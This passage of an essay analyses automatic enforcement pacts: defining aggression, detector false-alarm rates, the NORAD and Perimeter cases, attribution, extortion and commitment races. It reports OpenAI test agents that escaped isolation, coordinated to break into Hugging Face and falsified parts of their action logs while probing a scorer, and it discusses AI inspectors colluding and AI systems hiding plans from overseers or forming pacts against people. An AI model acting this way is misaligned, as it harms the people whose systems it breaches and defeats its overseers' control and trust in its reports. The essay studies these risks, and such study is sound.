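Once members can't refuse to act, their response depends on how the pact program determines that an attack has happened. The program outlined earlier took that finding as an input, along with the name of the aggressor, X. Suppose an explosion closes a port in Norway. The members need a definition of aggression that settles whether closing a port counts, evidence that there was an explosion and that it wasn't an accident, and attribution, meaning a finding about who caused it. Because their sources may disagree, they also need a rule for combining the reports into a single yes or no.

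### Writing down what counts as aggression

The League of Nations tried and failed to define aggression, as did three United Nations committees before a fourth produced the text that the General Assembly adopted in December 1974. In her introductory note *Definition of Aggression* (2008), the international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst attributes the delay partly to the Cold War and partly to a fear that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading. In 1951 the expert leading the UN International Law Commission's work on the subject thought that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition".

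The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. A program could check an act against such a list. But the UN Security Council may treat other acts as aggression too, and it may decide that a listed act was not aggression, for instance because it was too minor. Using force first is only prima facie evidence of aggression, and other circumstances can outweigh it.

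One item on the list is an attack on another state's "marine fleets". Some delegates worried that this would make a coastal state an aggressor for protecting its fish stocks, so they added a note preserving a state's rights within its own jurisdiction. A program that had the list without the note might have imposed an embargo on a state for patrolling its fisheries. According to Wilmshurst, the Security Council has rarely if ever used the definition for its intended purpose.

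Economists who study incomplete contracts would expect this problem, because the parties to a contract can't foresee every case, and some of the cases they do foresee depend on facts, such as intentions, that they could never prove to an outsider. It therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide the cases the contract leaves open. The 1974 definition gives that right to the Security Council. Under a fully automatic pact nobody has it, so the pact's program needs a default for anything the text doesn't cover. The obvious default is to do nothing, but that would let an aggressor attack in any way the text omits without triggering enforcement.

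To reach agreement, the drafters narrowed the item on armed bands to "sending" organised groups and left out organising and supporting them. This left a gap, because a government that arms a militia already across the border has a better legal defence than one that sends its own.

Exact thresholds also create gaps. Suppose the pact acts only when a state seizes more than 100 square kilometres in a year, and the aggressor takes 99 every year. If each seizure is worth 1 to it, after ten years it has the 10 it would have gained from open conquest in the earlier example, without ever risking the 20 it would lose if the members stopped it. If the pact applied the same limit to total seizures over ten years, it would act in the second year. This works for land, but different kinds of attack, such as severing a cable and hacking a bank, are much harder to add together.

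The members could also make the line uncertain by having their programs decide at random whether to respond to a small seizure. If the aggressor gains 1 from a seizure that goes unpunished and loses 20 under full enforcement, a 5 per cent chance of full enforcement gives each seizure an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the aggressor would do better to stop. But the members would occasionally go to war over a few villages. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for every seizure worth 1 deters the same conduct with less danger.

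### Why most alarms would be false

Even with a perfect definition of an attack, a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system that reads satellite images checks 1,000 incidents a day and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. It makes 365,000 checks a year, so it raises 3.65 false alarms. If a real attack comes once in ten years and the system detects 99 per cent of them, it raises 0.099 correct alarms a year. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore 0.099/(0.099 + 3.65), or about 2.6 per cent.

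Now suppose the pact acts only if a separate system, which reads ground sensors, agrees. If the ground system repeats 1 per cent of the satellite system's false alarms, false triggers fall to 0.0365 a year, or one in about 27 years. If it also catches 99 per cent of the attacks that the satellite system catches, about 73 per cent of triggers are real. This improvement depends almost entirely on how many errors the two systems share:

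| False alarms the ground system repeats | False triggers | Share of triggers that are real |
|---|---|---|
| No ground system | 3.65 a year | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.8 a year | 5% |
| 10% | one in 2.7 years | 21% |
| 1% | one in 27 years | 73% |

In the ten-member example, acting loses 2 and stopping an attack gains 5, so acting on a trigger is worthwhile only if it is at least 40 per cent likely to be real. The two systems reach that level only if they share less than about 4 per cent of their errors.

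Deterrence lowers the share of triggers that are real. If the pact reduces attacks from one in ten years to one in a hundred, only 21 per cent of triggers are real, even with the better pair of detectors. The pact can still be worth having. Over a century, each member gains 45 from the nine attacks prevented and loses about 7 to action wasted on false triggers. If each mistake also harms the wrongly accused state by 20, each member loses roughly another 7. Members can therefore have good reason to set up the pact even though they would have good reason to doubt a particular alarm, and a government free to decide after the alarm would often stay out.

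The rule for combining reports must balance false triggers against missed attacks. If either system alone could trigger the pact, there would be about 7.3 false triggers a year. If both had to agree, the pact would miss about 2 per cent of attacks, and an aggressor could prevent a response by disabling one system. If the pact instead requires any two of three systems to agree, it can still work after losing one. Under this rule, if each pair shares 1 per cent of its errors, false triggers occur at most once in nine years, and nearly half of all triggers are responses to real attacks. Reports from a detector that the suspected aggressor controls should not count.

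All of these figures measure accidental errors. A government that can study a detector may find images or messages that fool it, and could use them to hide an attack or frame a rival. The accidental error rate is then a poor predictor of how often the detector will be wrong.

### Two alarms with one source

On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, reported a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, and the warning system sent the simulated attack across the American nuclear command network. Several command posts could therefore see the same attack without independently confirming it. Radar sites, which collected their own data, detected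 no missiles. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly calm, so officials were sceptical from the start.

There were more false warnings the following year. A White House memo of 6 June 1980, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, records that computers at NORAD and the Strategic Air Command produced almost the same false information as on 3 June. Some bomber crews started their engines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the false warnings of these two years to causes including computer tests and worn-out chips. A rule that counted reports would have treated the two commands' screens as independent evidence, though the same fault could affect both.

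AI detectors could share faults in less visible ways. Two governments might build their systems separately but start from the same language model or train on much the same images, and both systems might then mistake the same fishing fleet for an invasion force. The members would have to measure how often their systems make the same mistakes, which would be slow using real incidents. At 3.65 false alarms a year, it would take about 27 years to collect 100. Simulated incidents would be quicker, but they would only work if the systems couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

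A detector may also fail because its safety filters block the evidence it needs to examine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this problem in the company's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so it had to use a model it could run on its own machines. A pact's detectors would need access to such models before a crisis.

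### A trigger that waited for the explosions

The Soviet Union's automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, relied on signs of attack that were much harder to produce by accident than an image on a warning screen. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on 13 November 1984 that began when the general staff sent a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocked the missiles. In a war, this would have let the station issue a launch order by itself if its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and it lost contact with the general staff. In the test, the station launched a rocket that relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then fired. Blair wrote that only a small crew had to be present, to carry out certain mechanical procedures.

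Later accounts give people a larger role. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the system was not totally automatic. In *Wired* magazine's version, which Gizmodo quotes, Perimeter shut down if the line to the general staff stayed open and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. If the line went dead, the authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty. The accounts don't make clear whether that officer was expected to use any judgement. This is the most important detail for an automatic pact, because an officer who can decline to launch can also hesitate.

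A training tape in a warning computer would not have met Perimeter's conditions, but Blair still thought that the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable and clearly rose in a crisis. None of the conditions in these accounts concerns who had attacked. The Soviet leadership had one main enemy in mind, whereas a pact's members would have to identify the aggressor.

### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

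AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but it didn't know which model was behind it and named no culprit.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company learned that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials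 among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found both the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Attribution therefore came a week after the attack ended, from comparing two companies' records. An embargo timed to begin on 16 July would have had no target. OpenAI also volunteered its half of the evidence, which a government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to do. The server's name was a clue, but attackers often work through other people's machines. These agents had used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies, so a rule that punished the owner of the nearest machine would have punished those customers.

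The case favours automatic triggers in one respect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. The tests resumed on 7 July after repairs. A rule that stopped all testing after any such breach would have interrupted the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

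Records from the attacker's side also need checking. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI for six days in all. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale. According to OpenAI, the agents' motive was to find the solutions to their test tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

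OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. If aggression requires that somebody "sent" the attackers, nobody committed it. Requiring intent would let any government excuse an attack by blaming its AI system, but ignoring intent would mean punishing accidents as if they were invasions. The members could instead require whoever operates a system to stop it and repair the damage within a fixed time, and treat failure to do so as aggression, though they would still have to find the operator first.

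### Checking an alarm without reopening the promise

The simplest protection against a false alarm is delay. If waiting a day exposes nine in ten of the false alarms that get past both detectors, false triggers fall to about one every 270 years, and about 96 per cent of triggers are responses to real attacks. An embargo that takes months to hurt loses little by starting a day late, though a fast invasion may succeed within that day. A delay brings back the risk of hesitation only if somebody can extend it, so the program should fix its length in advance.

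Perimeter may have served a similar purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes *Wired*'s report that two Soviet sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, described the system as a way to stop their own leaders from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This is the designers' account, but the same reasoning applies to a pact, whose members can wait for better evidence if they are sure enforcement will come.

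How long the members would have to wait depends on what they need to know. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of misbehaving AI agents could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. That suggests a graduated response. Agreement between two detectors could freeze the suspect's payments for a week, a preliminary finding about who was responsible could start an embargo, and only a fuller inquiry could lead to force. Mistakes at the early steps are easier to reverse. But an aggressor may bet that the members will never get past the freeze, much as the League began with partial sanctions and never extended them to oil. To prevent this, each step has to happen automatically once the evidence it requires is in, without a vote.

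Having a person confirm each alarm is the most tempting remedy, but it also endangers the promise most. With a single detector, a reviewer who rejected every alarm without looking would be right 97 per cent of the time, and people grow complacent when alarms are almost always false. After the 1979 warning, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Human review is therefore most useful after independent detectors have removed most of the false alarms.

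If every government must confirm the attack for itself, the pact repeats the approach of the League's 1921 resolutions. Instead, a small standing panel could have two days to declare an alarm false by majority vote. If it stayed silent or couldn't agree, enforcement would go ahead. To block enforcement, the aggressor would have to win over a majority of the panel, whereas it would need only one friend if confirmation had to be unanimous. Panel members could still let their fear of war affect how they judge the facts. This is less likely if they are chosen before anyone knows who the aggressor will be and are asked only what happened and who did it.

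An appeal after the members have acted gives them less room to hesitate than a review beforehand. Appeals suit payment freezes and embargoes, which members can lift, far better than bombing. Enforcement would have to continue while the appeal was pending, or every aggressor would appeal to gain time. The members would owe compensation to a state that won its appeal, and they should pay into a fund for this in advance so that none can leave the others to pay its share.

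## How the same commitments could serve threats and collusion

The design of a pact program doesn't limit it to punishing aggression. If its owners replace the trigger "X has attacked a member" with "X has refused to pay us", the program will count the bound members and act as before. Better binding and inspection make it more reliable for extortion as well as for defense.

### Threats that nobody can call off

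The hesitation that weakened the League's sanctions also protects the targets of threats. Suppose a government demands a payment of 5 from its neighbour and threatens sanctions under which the neighbour would lose 8 and the government 2. If the neighbour refuses, the government would lose 2 and gain nothing by imposing the sanctions, so the neighbour can reasonably treat the threat as a bluff. But if a program will impose the sanctions automatically, the neighbour loses 8 by refusing and 5 by paying, so it pays. Six members of the ten-member pact could extort payments from the other four in the same way. The penalty on outsiders is already a mild threat, although they need only carry the same burden as everyone else to avoid it.

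Leskelä argues that promises to cooperate will be easier to make credible than threats, because many ways of proving one's intentions require some effort from the other side. A government that hopes to gain from a pact has a reason to send inspectors, but one that expects a threat has a reason not to, since a threat it can't verify puts less pressure on it. Leskelä compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly get a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages if nobody pays.

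Anyone can understand a simple destructive device, such as a bomb on a timer, without examining its owner's intentions. Such devices are unsuitable for most contracts, which need more detail, but a threat doesn't need that detail. The first commitments that AI systems can make convincingly might therefore be destructive ones.

The argument is also weaker inside a pact, where members have already agreed to inspect one another. A member could write a threat into its program, knowing the others would see it at the next routine inspection. Inspectors could reject any program with triggers that are not on an agreed list. Similarly, Leskelä hopes that a shared arbitrator could include rules against extortion, which most parties should favour because extortion destroys value on average. But the drafters would have to define extortion, and "join us or lose our trade" could count as either extortion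 or ordinary enforcement.

### Deflecting a threat

Some researchers accept that AI systems may threaten one another, and try to limit the harm when a threat fails. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes Bob, a business owner whose AI agent negotiates for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, harming Bob and wasting her money.

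Bob can prepare by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what he cares about. He tells the agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Suppose the advertisements would lose Bob $1,000 of business, his agent refuses one threat in five, and Alice always carries out a refused threat. If she switches to burning money, Bob saves $200 per threat on average and Alice is no worse off.

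This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would otherwise have bargained. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and he and Conitzer later developed the more general idea. The main attraction of safe Pareto improvements is that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, a point DiGiovanni (2026) emphasises in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

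Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. They wanted a model to respond to both in the same way. Training a model to do this worked much better than instructing it to. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context, unaware that the original threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. They trained GPT-3.5, which is now old, so current models may respond differently.

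A surrogate goal does not stop Alice from making threats, and Bob may still lose the market. The goal also fails if she doesn't believe that his agent cares about the burned money. Even if she does believe this, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob makes his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

### The race to bind first

A target could instead bind itself never to give in. Threatening it would then be pointless, but only if it bound itself before the threatener did. Each side therefore wants to go first, and as in the game of Chicken, both can end up committed and get the worst outcome for each.

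Two governments claim the same strait, and each can hold out for control or give way. The payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, with the first government's payoff listed first:

| First government | Second gives way | Second holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Holds out | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

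If the first government visibly binds itself to hold out, the second gets 1 by giving way or −9 by fighting, so it gives way and the first gets 5. The payoffs would be reversed if the second had bound itself earlier, so binding first is worth 4 points. If both bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, they fight and get −9 each.

That danger may not stop them. Suppose a government expects that its rival has already bound itself or soon will, so waiting brings a payoff of 1. If r is the chance that the rival has already bound itself unseen, binding now brings 5(1 − r) − 9r = 5 − 14r on average, which is more than 1 whenever r is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If one such race in ten ends with both sides bound and each side wins half of the others, they average 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 each, compared with the 3 each would have got from sharing the strait.

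In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who choose solely by expected consequences can get caught in commitment races, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they themselves give in to any credible threat. The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on the date. An agent that commits before studying its rival can't be swayed by what the rival has done, while one that studies first may have to adapt.

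Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. Suppose countries A and B have 10 units of river water to divide, and B can use at most 6. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each country 5. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each country the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 6.25 and B receives 3.75. If A's system insists on the second standard and B's on the first, their demands add up to 11.25 units, and each system concludes that the other is a bully and punishes it.

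Kokotajlo argues that even systems clever enough to bind themselves could fail to see this coming, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do it before they have thought enough. He also expects AI systems to have fewer safeguards than people do, since a system can make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, and some may be harder to retaliate against. But he is not certain the problem is large. His argument depends on agents that always give in to a credible commitment, and capable systems may not do so.

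B's system could, for example, accept A's demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80 per cent of the time. Because 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, the demand would bring A less on average than the 5 that B considers fair, and A would have no reason to make it. If A had already bound itself, the two would fail to agree about one time in five, instead of every time if B always refused. This deters A only if A learns of B's policy before committing, which again depends on who commits first.

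### Commitments that adjust to one another

Programs that make conditional commitments can still clash, although being able to read each other's code should help them avoid it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show how this can happen in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. For example, suppose two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. Each person gets a payoff of 3 from meeting at their own favourite time, 1 from meeting at the other's favourite or at a third time, and nothing if they don't meet.

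An assistant could demand its owner's favourite time but give way to any program that always demands the other time. If each person expects the other to send this flexible program, each does best by sending a program that always demands their own favourite time. Both people then send unyielding programs, which fail to agree on a time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs would accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions. In this example, they could settle on the third meeting time and get 1 each.

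In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the dispute over the strait, that payoff is 1, which a side receives when it gives way while the other holds out. The guarantee assumes that programs can read one another exactly and that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate.

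A floor of 1 is much better than −9, but it gives each government much less reason to be moderate. A government that expects at least 1 after a clash loses nothing by holding out, and might get 5. Both may hold out and end up with as little as 1 each, when they could have shared the strait and got 3 each.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid changing the incentives by replacing the whole dispute with a milder one of the same shape. In their example, the second government has another option, which is to withdraw completely. This is worth 8 to the first government and 0 to the second, which would never choose it unprompted because giving way is always better. The two governments agree to settle their dispute by each writing "hold out" or "give way" on a piece of paper, and commit to actions and payments that produce these payoffs:

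| What they write | Original dispute | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold out | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First holds out, second gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First gives way, second holds out | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if only the first government writes "hold out", the second withdraws and the first gives it 3 of the 8. If both write it, they fight with probability 5/12 and otherwise share the strait, for an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither government has a new reason to change what it writes. Both are at least as well off as before in every case, even if they disagree about which case is likely.

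For the same reason, the replacement does not slow the race. Binding first now brings 5 − 7r and waiting brings 3, so racing is still worthwhile whenever r is below 2/7. The only benefit is that a tie does less damage. An agreement that changed only the payoff from a fight, from −9 to −2, would be worse in one respect, because governments would then race at any r below 4/7.

The governments also have to choose among possible replacements and may fight over that choice instead. In simulated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common but generally made it harder to agree on one. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might also make early commitments that rule out such improvements.

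In an enforcement pact, the race is mainly over who has to do the enforcing. Promises to enforce if the others are bound don't conflict, since each member wants the others to be bound. But a government could also bind itself to join only if it never has to act. The ten-member pact can work with four such governments, but not with five. The drafters could make new commitments binding only after a month and cancel any that conflict, but governments would then compete to register theirs first.

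### Whom the pact protects

Members might avoid extortion and races and still agree on a pact that harms everybody else. The folk theorem guarantees each player at least its minimum payoff, but this guarantee doesn't extend to anyone else. Suppose ten AI systems can seize a resource that people depend on, with each system gaining 1 and the people losing 20. The net loss is 10, but no system gains by refusing. If the pact also imposes a penalty of 3 on systems that stay outside, even one that would rather spare the people may join.

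In Duclaux and colleagues' study of partial transparency, mutual cooperation is the outcome to prevent. They consider safety methods in which AI systems check one another's work. If each system is tempted to report the other but both would do better if both stayed silent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the people relying on the checks want both to report. A program like DUPOC, which is good at cooperating in a pact, would also be good at colluding with another system to stay silent.

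Members of a pact need to know a great deal about one another, but oversight may be safer if the systems know little. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency as something a designer can control. Drafters can use the thresholds to decide how much to reveal, and overseers may be able to use the same thresholds to decide how much to withhold. But systems may learn something useful just from knowing that they share a base model or a developer.

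A pact would probably need to do both, because AI systems may carry out its inspections. If the British and French inspectors were copies of the same model, each might approve the other's program in exchange for approval of its own. Members could publish their short pact programs but keep the inspectors' models separate, and have people recheck a random sample of the results, though collusion would still be possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together without any binding program, so denying AI systems the means to make commitments might not prevent collusion either. The devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton designed, which share secrets only with other bound parties, could help colluding systems hide their plans from their human overseers.

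Goldstein describes how AI systems might form a pact of their own. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for shared research and adopt rules for joint decisions. Later they might fund police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AI systems. Those forces could grow strong enough to resist small states. The pact might be purely defensive at first, but people would appear in it only as possible aggressors.

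Such systems might also have little reason to adopt the limits people want in a war. Goldstein points out that human enemies can agree to spare cities and civilians because both sides have them. AI systems may have neither, so such an agreement would benefit only one side.

People could try to prevent this by writing the first pacts themselves. They could define attacks on people as aggression, require every member's program to include that definition, and make leaving difficult. Leskelä suggests that AI companies or safety organisations could build the first arbitrator and so set its rules. Systems that joined later and wanted a different pact would have to persuade many others to switch at the same time.

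How long this advantage would last is uncertain. If AI systems later redesign themselves to be readable, as Leskelä suggests, they may become much better at making commitments than the first systems were. People would then have written the first pacts for systems that couldn't reliably keep them, and the more capable later systems might prefer to write their own.

A share in enforcement gives people more than a mention in the pact. If the pact requires eight of its ten members to act and people control three of them, the seven AI members can't use it alone. But the people controlling those three could also block action against a human aggressor, which brings back the hesitation that the program was supposed to remove. The seven could also sign a second pact that requires only six. Inspectors could forbid such side agreements if they found them, but six members are enough to stop an attack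 and may well be enough to carry one out. The human share therefore matters most while the AI members need something that people control, such as chips, electricity or licences.

Goldstein would instead give AI systems a stake in human institutions, by granting them citizenship in existing states or by founding a democratic AI state. A system with rights to lose has a reason to protect the arrangement that grants those rights, whatever its other goals. But this would give AI systems a permanent say in whom the pact protects, and they might eventually outvote the people who admitted them.

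A pact written by humans might still leave some people unprotected. Ten governments could write one that defends each of them against any armed challenger, including its own citizens. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a program bound by the pact could not refuse.
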